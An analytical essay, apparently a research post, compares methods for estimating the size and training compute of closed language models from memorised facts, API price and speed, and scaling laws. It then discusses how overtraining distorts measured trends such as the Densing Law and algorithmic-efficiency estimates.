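That inference is too strong, because all three bounds come from the pairwise test, which can only return the size of one of the 19 dense models, none of which has between 124 and 405 billion parameters. The test also gave 111 billion for two open mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion. Three models with the same bound could therefore differ in size by a factor of two or more.

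A lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 is compatible with an estimate of 2.2 trillion, because a lower bound rules out only smaller sizes. But Nikolić's dense equivalents make some of Li's figures hard to accept. Each of the 16 open mixture-of-experts models had at most about five times as many total parameters as its dense equivalent. If that held for OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 would have at most about 620 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 mini at most about 105 billion, both below the bottom of Li's bands. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 can be reconciled.

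It isn't clear which method is wrong about GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and its mini version hardly ever refuse to answer, and since wrong answers aren't penalised, some of their guesses on hard questions will have earned credit, which could make the models look too large. But Nikolić warns that heavy fine-tuning, or suppressing famous texts for copyright reasons, would make a model look too small.

The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 contradict each other. Nikolić's lower bound is 405 billion parameters, while Li's formula gives 49 billion, with a range that extends only to about 160 billion. Nikolić's bound is more believable here, because refusals explain Li's low figure.

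### Whether longer training makes a model look larger

Longer training repeats each fact and each famous text more often, so the model should memorise more of them and look larger on both tests. Maia Polo and colleagues found that scores on knowledge tests depend strongly on training tokens as well as model size. The effect should fade as the model's capacity fills, and Li cites evidence that models memorise until it is full.

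It is hard to say when that happens. At the loss the corrected scaling law predicts for Chinchilla, its 20 training tokens per parameter contain about 57 bits the model failed to predict, roughly 16 times what one parameter can hold. So even a compute-optimal model sees far more information than it can store. Further training may mostly change what it keeps, favouring facts that recur over text it saw once.

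Li's errors on open models can help test whether overtraining inflates the estimates. If it does, the most overtrained models should be the ones whose size is overestimated. Two of the errors Li mentions seem relevant. The estimates for several small Qwen models are only 0.3 to 0.4 times their real size. The full results in the July version give Llama 3.1 70B 58 billion parameters, which is slightly too low, but the text still mentions an estimate about four times too high, left over from the first version's scoring.

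The table compares the July estimates with training data for 12 dense models.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Li's estimate | Estimate ÷ true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 116B | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 214 | 58B | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 248 | 40B | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 519 | 25B | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1,125 | 26B | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 17B | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,875 | 9B | 1.1 |
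| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | 0.6B | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,570 | 16B | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,500 | 14B | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9,000 | 0.9B | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 60,000 | 0.15B | 0.2 |

The table doesn't show the expected pattern. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the last column and tokens per parameter is −0.4, or about +0.1 without Qwen3 0.6B. The most overtrained model is estimated at a quarter of its real size. The results for mixture-of-experts models are no more consistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 113 tokens per total parameter, is estimated at 5.4 times its real size, but Llama 4 Scout, with 367, is estimated at a third of its real size.

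However, this is weak evidence that overtraining has no effect. Ten of the 12 developers' training runs used between 14 and 36 trillion tokens, so the ratio varies mainly because the sizes do, and the formula already accounts for size. The check needs models of the same size trained on very different amounts of data. Differences in post-training also make the check less reliable. Meta used about the same amount of data for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet the estimates for both the 8B and the 70B model halved from one release to the next.

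Kimi K2 comes closer to a proper experiment, because Moonshot made K2.5 by doubling its training data while keeping its size at a trillion parameters. Li's estimate rises from 682 billion parameters for K2 to 1.4 trillion for K2.5. But K2.5 is the landmark that defines tier 5, so it answers that tier's questions correctly by construction. Li's estimate for K2.6, a later release of the same size, is 909 billion. Li tested K2.6 with thinking on and K2 with thinking off, which could account for the entire increase over K2.

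Developers have trained on more and more tokens per parameter over time, so release dates offer another clue to the effect of overtraining. Li fitted accuracy to size and release date for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, mainly to test the "Densing Law", a claim that capability per parameter doubles every few months. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. At that rate, a model would look about 1.3 times larger than a model of the same size released a year earlier.

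Epoch AI's list implies that tokens per total parameter grew 2.3× a year up to mid-2025. If that growth caused all of the improvement, tenfold overtraining would make a model look about twice its real size. Given the uncertainty in Li's trend alone, the inflation could be anywhere from none to about fivefold, and a rise in refusals over the same period could have hidden part of the effect. The corrected Chinchilla law implies similar inflation for sizes inferred from loss. Under that law, a hundredfold excess of data makes Llama 3 8B look 4.2 times too large, or roughly twofold for each tenfold excess. So there is no good evidence yet that testing memory instead of general ability reduces the distortion from overtraining.

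Nikolić handles training duration by assuming that size matters more than everything else that affects next-word accuracy. Nikolić acknowledges that z would have measured training duration instead of size if duration had varied widely among the reference models while size stayed about the same.

By contrast, the reference models (the Llama 3.1, Hermes and Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 3 27B) range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but all had 14 to 18 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The close fit shows that size dominates when the amount of data hardly changes, but it can't show what happens to a closed model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Kricheli and colleagues' warning about scaling studies with too little variety also applies here.

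Nikolić also checked that models have had similar exposure to the famous texts, by comparing which texts are easiest for each model. The rankings agree closely, with an average correlation of 0.91. But training a model on twice as much of the same kind of data would double its exposure to every text without changing the ranking, so the check can't detect differences in training duration.

Overtraining could therefore make one of Nikolić's lower bounds too high. The two Hermes models come from a base trained on only 39 tokens per parameter. A dense model with 250 billion parameters and far more training might beat them, and would then receive a lower bound of 405 billion. The bounds have more margin for mixture-of-experts models, because sparsity usually pushes the estimates well below the total size.

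### From total size to training compute

The amount a model recalls can give the order of magnitude of its total parameters, if it rarely refuses to answer. Nikolić's bounds are the safer guide to a model's minimum size, and Li's estimates are better treated as a rough ranking, especially above a trillion parameters.

Neither method measures training compute, which depends on active parameters and training tokens. If GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters in total, and the active share is between a thirty-third (as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and an eighth (as in the sparse K2-Horizon model), it has 67 to 275 billion active parameters. With 15 to 45 trillion training tokens, its training compute would be between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Including Li's 90% band on the total size widens the range to more than a factor of 100.

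## Size inferred from price and speed, and combined with compute

If a company keeps a model's size secret, an outsider who knows the hardware can still estimate it from the model's speed and price, which customers can see. To generate a token, the chips have to read parameters from memory and perform about two operations for each active parameter, which takes time and money. This method doesn't require assuming anything about how many tokens the developer trained the model on, so overtraining doesn't bias the estimate.

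### How size limits speed

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with a dense model on a single chip:

time per token = the larger of p × N / B and 2 × N × b / F

Here p is the number of bytes that store each parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, F is the number of operations it can perform per second, and b is the number of requests in a batch. The first term is the time spent reading and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the total time.

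Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory, so reading the whole model once takes 21 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 47 tokens a second. Adding requests to a batch doesn't slow anyone down until the batch reaches about 300. After that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so larger batches make users wait longer without lowering the provider's cost per token.

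Providers generate tokens faster by splitting a model across several chips, so that each chip reads only part of it. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and with enough chips these exchanges take up most of the time. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, the shortest possible time per token grows as the cube root of the model's size, N, if the number of layers stays the same. A model one-eighth the size is then only twice as fast. Near that limit, an outsider who misjudges the attainable speed by a factor of two gets the size wrong by a factor of eight.

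Mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty, because a single request uses only the active parameters but a batch of requests uses many different experts. If each token uses a thirty-second of the experts, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96% of them, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model. The cost of output in a busy service therefore reflects total parameters. The cost of input mostly reflects active parameters, because chips process many prompt tokens together, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck, and the amount of arithmetic depends on active parameters.

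Erdil's full model also includes network delays and the memory that holds each conversation. It gives these results for H100 chips rented at $2 an hour:

| Model | Total parameters | Highest possible speed (tokens/s) | Speed at an efficient trade-off (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
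| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B active) | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8T (estimate) | 106 | 61 | $4.53 |

DeepSeek-V3 would look like the smallest of the four models if judged by speed alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B run at the same speed, but GPT-4 costs more than three times as much. An outsider needs both speed and price to estimate a model's size, and even together they don't cleanly separate total from active parameters.

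The method can be tested on open-weight models. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million tokens. According to an early version of Erdil's model, that speed was within a factor of two of the maximum, and the price was less than twice the cost of the chips. But many companies can host Llama, and competition keeps their markups low. A closed model's owner faces no competition from other hosts of the same model.

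### The December 2024 estimates

In a December 2024 newsletter for Epoch AI, Erdil used an earlier cost model to estimate the size of closed models. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charging $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to run comfortably above 100 tokens a second at OpenAI's price for GPT-4o. Erdil put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which makes GPT-4o about 200 billion, and warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

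Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at only about 60 tokens a second and charged $15 per million output tokens. At that speed and price, a very well optimised system might have just covered the cost of serving the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was charging well above its costs, so the model had to be smaller than GPT-4. Its speed also held up well on inputs of 100,000 tokens. Erdil estimated that it had about 400 billion parameters.

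These are estimates of total parameters. GPT-4 was by most accounts a mixture-of-experts model, so a scaled-down version would have far fewer than 200 billion active parameters. The GPT-4o estimate fits the evidence from memorised text quite well, since it lies between Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion and Li's estimate of 390 billion.

### Why models shrank, and whether they grew again

If the estimates are right, leading models shrank by nearly a factor of ten in less than two years. Erdil attributed this only partly to overtraining in response to heavy demand. Developers had also moved from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's, which favours smaller models at any budget, and had learned to distil large models into small ones. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled, but Dario Amodei has said that no larger model was involved in training Sonnet.

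The other two explanations concern reasoning and synthetic data. Speed matters more if a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token it shows the user. A developer who trains on synthetic text can use more compute without adding parameters or training tokens, because each token takes more compute to produce. The formula C = 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate the text, so a model can look compute-optimal by its ratio of tokens to parameters but have used far more compute than the formula gives.

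Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to continue, because the switch to Chinchilla scaling could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again, and better chips would make larger models affordable. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of ten over three years.

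The growth that Erdil predicted in the first forecast seems to have come about a year late. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably larger than GPT-4, but GPT-5 was probably much smaller than GPT-4.5. The leading open models of 2025 all had well under 1.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, was still slightly smaller in 2026. Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion. Li estimates 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, though the lower ends of both ranges are below 1.8 trillion. The second forecast runs until 2028, and nothing so far suggests a tenfold increase.

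### Why price and speed now reveal less

The 2024 estimates relied on a known type of chip and a guess at the markup, and both have become harder to determine. Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI's margin after serving costs was about 50% in 2024, based on roughly $3.7 billion of revenue and $1.8 billion spent on serving. That is an average over all products, including subscriptions, so the margin on any one model could be very different.

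Prices also follow competitors' prices. Willison, in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, notes that OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same as Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. The predecessors of both models cost $10 and $50. It is unlikely that the two companies built models with equal serving costs and then cut those costs by the same fifth.

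The companies also charge differently for long prompts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles the input price of its GPT-5.6 models and raises the output price by 50% for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rates at any prompt length.

Hardware has changed just as much. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that by late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 depended mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a cost model for Nvidia chips may not apply to either. OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, which SemiAnalysis watched run DeepSeek R1 at over 700 tokens a second for a single user. Erdil calculated a maximum of 215 tokens a second on H100s for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1. An outsider who saw 700 tokens a second and assumed H100s would greatly underestimate the model's size.

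Even among Nvidia systems, a large model no longer has to be slow. A rack of 72 GB300 chips, each reading about 8 terabytes a second, can read 1.8 trillion 8-bit parameters in about 3 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute provided about 1.8 times as much serving capacity. Anyone using last year's cost model could mistake that improvement for smaller models.

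Software can also make a model's size harder to infer from its speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model drafts five tokens at a time and the large one accepts each with 80% probability, Erdil's formula gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. After accounting for the overhead of drafting, Erdil finds that this makes Llama 3 70B about two-thirds faster at the same cost per token and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. Text quality is the same either way, and users can't easily tell whether a provider is using speculative decoding.

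Lower precision has a similar effect, because reading time depends on p × N. A model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes as long to read as a model with half as many parameters stored at 8 bits.

### GPT-4o's training tokens

An estimate of size becomes more useful alongside a separate estimate of training compute. Rearranging the compute formula gives the number of training tokens and the ratio of tokens to parameters:

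D = C / (6N)

D/N = C / (6N²)

N is the number of active parameters. This calculation doesn't need a scaling law, so it can show how overtrained a closed model is instead of assuming a degree of overtraining.

For GPT-4o, the benchmark-based estimate of training compute is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all 200 billion parameters in Erdil's estimate are active, OpenAI trained the model on about 32 trillion tokens, or 160 per parameter, and k is 8. If only 50 billion are active, the same compute implies about 127 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per active parameter, and k is about 127, close to Pope's guess of 100 for frontier models.

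For the same compute, the 20-to-1 rule would have given 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Compared with the 200-billion-parameter version, that overestimates the parameters and underestimates the tokens, each by a factor of 2.8.

Errors in size matter more than errors in compute because the ratio depends on N squared. A compute estimate that is twice the true value doubles the ratio, while a size estimate that is twice the true value reduces the ratio to a quarter of its true value. If both estimates are off by a factor of two in opposite directions, the ratio is off by a factor of eight. If the two errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two, the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 4.7.

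The table shows tokens per active parameter for GPT-4o, with the implied training tokens in brackets. The outer columns use the ends of Epoch AI's estimated range for GPT-4o's training compute, which Epoch AI produced to work out what the training run cost OpenAI.

| Active parameters | C = 1 × 10²⁵ | C = 3.8 × 10²⁵ | C = 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50B | 670 (33T) | 2,500 (127T) | 3,300 (167T) |
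| 100B | 170 (17T) | 630 (63T) | 830 (83T) |
| 200B | 42 (8T) | 160 (32T) | 210 (42T) |
| 400B | 10 (4T) | 40 (16T) | 52 (21T) |

The ratios span a factor of more than 300, but some combinations are much more believable than others. Meta trained Llama 3, released a month before GPT-4o, on 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 420 billion active parameters, twice Erdil's estimate of the total parameter count. So either OpenAI used much more data than Meta, or the compute estimate is too high, or the model is larger than Erdil inferred from its price and speed.

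An overestimate of compute seems the most likely explanation. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high for mixture-of-experts models, as the comparison within the K2-Horizon family suggested, and Epoch AI's range extends well below 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 10²⁵ FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, GPT-4o would have about 110 billion active parameters, well below a total of 200 billion, and a ratio of about 135 tokens per active parameter. However, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on images and audio, so it may have had more tokens available than Meta did for a text model.

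Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imputed compute of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters imply 15 trillion training tokens if the model is dense, or 38 per parameter, almost the same ratio as Llama 3.1 405B. If only a quarter of the parameters are active, they imply 60 trillion tokens, or 600 per active parameter. The evidence is therefore compatible with both a nearly compute-optimal model and one with a k of 30.

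### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 is one of the few closed models whose training compute can be checked separately against hardware. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the 400 trillion operations a second per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the training run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle of that range is about 2.7 × 10²⁶, about four times the estimate from benchmark scores.

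GPT-4.5's price suggests that the model was also very large. *GPT 4.5*, a reference page on the model, lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices it gives for GPT-4o. If price were proportional to size, GPT-4.5 would have 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Under the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per active parameter, 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train 1.5 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. This is compatible with the price-based estimate if at least half of the parameters are active. GPT-4.5 may therefore be one closed model that the compute-optimal rule describes reasonably well.

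GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for it, a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's price. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because reinforcement learning had become a better use of money than more pre-training. If pre-training GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, the tenfold saving mentioned earlier would have cut that to $20 million, with the same $2 million spent on post-training.

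OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, because tests on a large model take more time and compute, good post-training data was scarce, and rivals were catching up. Epoch AI is less sure that serving costs influenced the choice, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into one that was cheap to serve.

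Judged by its benchmark scores, GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5, or 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For that much compute, the 20-to-1 rule gives about 8 trillion parameters, more than five times its estimate for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's price was one-fifteenth of GPT-4.5's.

The supply of chips rules this out. A run of that size would have occupied 2.4 million H100s for 90 days. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. Josh You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up so many, because OpenAI also needed chips for its customers and its experiments.

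Overtraining can't explain the error in compute, because it makes estimates based on capability too low, and this one is far too high. Better post-training must have outweighed the effect of overtraining. Both make estimates of size too high, so a small, overtrained model with excellent post-training looks much larger than it is.

### Estimates for the flagships of 2026

In June 2026, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tried to do without a cost model altogether. They fitted a power law relating input price to parameter count for models of known size, with a separate fit for each year, and then inverted it to estimate the size of closed models. Their results are far higher than those from tests of memorised knowledge:

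| Model | Input price per million tokens | Size from price | Range | Size from memorised knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 45.9T | 14T–150T | 1.6T (Li), at least 433B (Nikolić) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 16.5T | 5.1T–54T | at least 405B (Nikolić) |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11.5T | 3.5T–38T | 1.1T (Li), at least 111B (Nikolić) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6T | 230B–12T | at least 405B (Nikolić) |

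The price-based estimates are hard to believe. At 8 bits per parameter, a 46-trillion-parameter model's weights alone would more than fill two of the largest current 72-chip racks. Kimi K3 allows a direct test of the formula. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for it, the same as Anthropic charges for Sonnet 4.6, so the formula also gives it 16.5 trillion parameters. It actually has 2.8 trillion, which is below the bottom of the range.

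Part of the problem is statistical. The 2026 estimates rise with the square of the price, so a model that costs twice as much is estimated to be four times as large. These estimates come from inverting a fit that predicts price from size. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.58, so inverting it exaggerates the differences in size. A regression that predicted size from price directly would have an exponent of about 1.2 instead of 2. In the 2025 fit, estimated size rises with the cube of the price. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, so its estimated size is 1,900 times as large, at 145,000 trillion parameters. Premoli and colleagues reject that figure and suggest that the price includes a premium unrelated to size.

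A cost model at least gives a sensible ceiling on active parameters. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 70% of its peak 8-bit speed, the cap that Erdil assumes. Processing a million input tokens then costs about 79 cents per trillion active parameters. At $8 per million input tokens, OpenAI and Anthropic would break even on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 if each model had 10 trillion active parameters. A 50% margin would imply 5 trillion, and a 90% margin 1 trillion. Both margins are conceivable, and because the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on N squared, the difference between them alone changes that ratio by a factor of 25.

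Memory sets a rough limit on a model's total size. If a model has to fit in one rack with 10 to 20 terabytes of memory, and half of that is reserved for users' conversations, it can have at most 5 to 10 trillion 8-bit parameters. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are just below this range. A developer can spread a larger model over several racks, but it will answer more slowly.

Other published figures add less than they seem to. Thompson uses price as one of several clues to a model's size, but the token estimates start from an assumed ratio of tokens to size, so dividing one by the other partly recovers that ratio.

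The supply of training data may be more informative for the very largest models. You (2025) did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. With that much compute, a model with 1 trillion active parameters would need 167 trillion tokens. With the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, the model would need 3.7 trillion active parameters and would get only 12 tokens for each. Unless closed developers have several times as much data, or repeat their data several times, a flagship model trained at that scale can't be heavily overtrained, however many people use it.

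## What the errors do to measured trends in training efficiency

Forecasters want to know how quickly the resources needed for a given level of ability are falling. Some track model size, which matters most for the cost of serving, and others track training compute. The compute trend matters for regulation because, as methods improve, more capable models can be trained below a fixed threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years at the slowest rate and 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP at the fastest.

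An overtrained model has more ability per parameter than a compute-optimal model, but less ability per unit of training compute. If developers overtrain more every year, ability per parameter seems to improve faster than their methods do, and ability per unit of compute seems to improve more slowly.

### Two Llama models of the same size

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and Llama 3 70B nine months later. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla law for both, which assumes that Meta's methods didn't improve in between.

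| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70B | 70B | none |
| Training tokens | 2T | 15T | 7.5× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5× |
| Size of an equally good compute-optimal model | 87B | 186B | 2.1× |
| Training compute of that model (FLOP) | 8.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.4× |

Ability per parameter would appear to improve 2.1-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. But Meta used 7.5 times as much training compute for a gain equivalent to 4.4 times as much, so training efficiency would seem to halve each year. If better methods had really cut the compute needed by 3× a year, the measured reduction would be only 1.5× a year.

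The compute bias reverses when developers start below the optimal ratio. Gopher used about twice the compute that a compute-optimal model of equal quality would have needed, so the move to Chinchilla's ratio counted as a gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to that correction and the earlier switch to the transformer architecture. Both gains grow with compute, so measured efficiency can keep rising after the methods have stopped changing. A trend that starts before 2022 includes a one-off gain from correcting the ratio, which later overtraining partly reverses.

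### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures ability per parameter directly. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores.

To build the reference, they trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to their loss on benchmark answers, with no irreducible loss and with a and b in place of A and B. They then used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to benchmark scores. Working backwards, a model's score gives a loss, L, and the loss gives an effective size once the reference model's training data, D₀, is fixed. They fix it at 1 trillion tokens:

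effective size = (a / (L − b/D₀^β))^(1/α)

Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. A later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). At that rate, the highest density grows about elevenfold a year.

The obvious objection is that the formula fixes the reference models' training text at a trillion tokens. Llama 3 had 15 trillion, so everything it gained from the other 14 trillion counts as density. Replacing the reference formula with the corrected Chinchilla law shows how much this matters. All the models below are assumed to use the same methods, so any density other than 1 comes only from the amount of text.

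| Model | Training tokens | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2T | 9.6B | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15T | 23B | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2T | 151B | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15T | 1.5T | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6T | none | – |

Density rises tenfold in the nine months between the two 70B models, with no improvement in methods. This means it doubles every 2.7 months, faster than the Densing Law's rate. Llama 3.1 405B has no effective size, because under the scaling law even an infinitely large model trained on only a trillion tokens couldn't match it.

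The effect is much weaker for small models, though, and the densest models are small. Xiao and colleagues estimate a density below 0.1 for Llama 1 and about 3 for two of the densest later models, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, an increase of at least thirtyfold. Training an 8B model on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens instead of Llama 1's 1.4 trillion would raise its density only 2.4-fold. By this estimate, the extra text explains about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

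Both the estimate and the original measurement are rough. None of the reference models was trained on more than about 50 billion tokens, so the figure for a trillion tokens is a twentyfold extrapolation. The models' ratios ranged only from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, which gives less than half the variance that Kricheli and colleagues' test requires. Every effective size depends on the term b/D₀^β, which is therefore poorly determined.

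Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better training text, and regard it as real progress. That view is reasonable for a company that pays to serve a model, since a model half the size is cheaper to run however its developer achieved that size. It is less reasonable to read the trend as progress in algorithms, or to extend it far into the future. Under the corrected law, unlimited text would raise an 8B model's density from 2.9 to at most 7, which is about 1.3 more doublings, or less than five months of the published trend.

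The theory behind the measure also assumes that "fully trained" models built in the same way have the same density whatever their size. Under the Chinchilla law, no model is ever fully trained, and models built with identical methods have densities from 1.4 to 21. A simple fix would be to set D₀ to the number of tokens the tested model was trained on, which would give every model in the table a density of exactly 1.

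Distillation may also explain why small models have improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) separates training costs from serving costs and argues that distillation from improving large models explains most of the fall in serving costs. Xiao and colleagues' results offer only mixed support. Of the pruned or distilled models they tested, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect that the others were trained too little after compression, which would again make the amount of training text the important variable.

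### Factual recall as a test

Li tested the Densing Law on the obscure factual questions described earlier. If ability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a given size should rise by about 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.19). Even the top of its 95% interval would mean a doubling only about every 14 months.

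This result is more robust than Li's size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the trend on the first version of the data with separate constants for each developer and each model family, without the thinking variants, and without the open models that define the question tiers. The slope always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

Li describes the Densing Law as falsified. Sturb and LawrenceC think that goes too far, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts. Li's own comparison of published scores supports them:

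| Test | Change in score at a given size (points per month) |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.82 |
| MMLU | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure rests on only 10 models, but it agrees with Li's test. Li's trend is an average over all models, while the Densing Law follows the densest model at each date. So Li's result refutes the idea that stored facts become twice as compact every few months, but it does not settle whether the law holds for reasoning and coding.

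Sturb and LawrenceC also ask whether the Densing Law might only reflect small models being trained with more and more compute. Li's result is some evidence against that. In Maia Polo and colleagues' fit, extra training tokens help knowledge much more than reasoning, so if longer training were the main cause, factual recall should have improved most. Instead, factual recall barely improved while GPQA scores rose. Better training text for reasoning, or text chosen to resemble the benchmarks, fits this pattern better. Post-training may explain part of the rise in published scores, but it can't explain the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues tested only base models.

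### Trends in training compute

The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had. The post combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it fits a line over time to the training compute of the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls about 60× a year by a weighted average of the lines, and 16× by the median.

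The measured annual fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability level ranges from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, depending on the level. One objection is that the starting points are too high because they were set by models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. Grok-3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week of improvement in algorithms.

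Removing both models lowers the average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×, so these two alone don't produce the result. The objection still partly holds, because the method can only use models whose training compute is known or estimated. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok-3's level first, perhaps with less compute, but it is missing from the data because there is no good estimate of its compute.

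Ho and colleagues had the same problem when they compared models directly in this way. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate of improvement continued for a year, training efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Their direct estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they consider the method unreliable.

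They prefer a formula in which a model's score on their capability scale depends on its training compute, F, and the quality of its methods, b:

capability = k × log F + b

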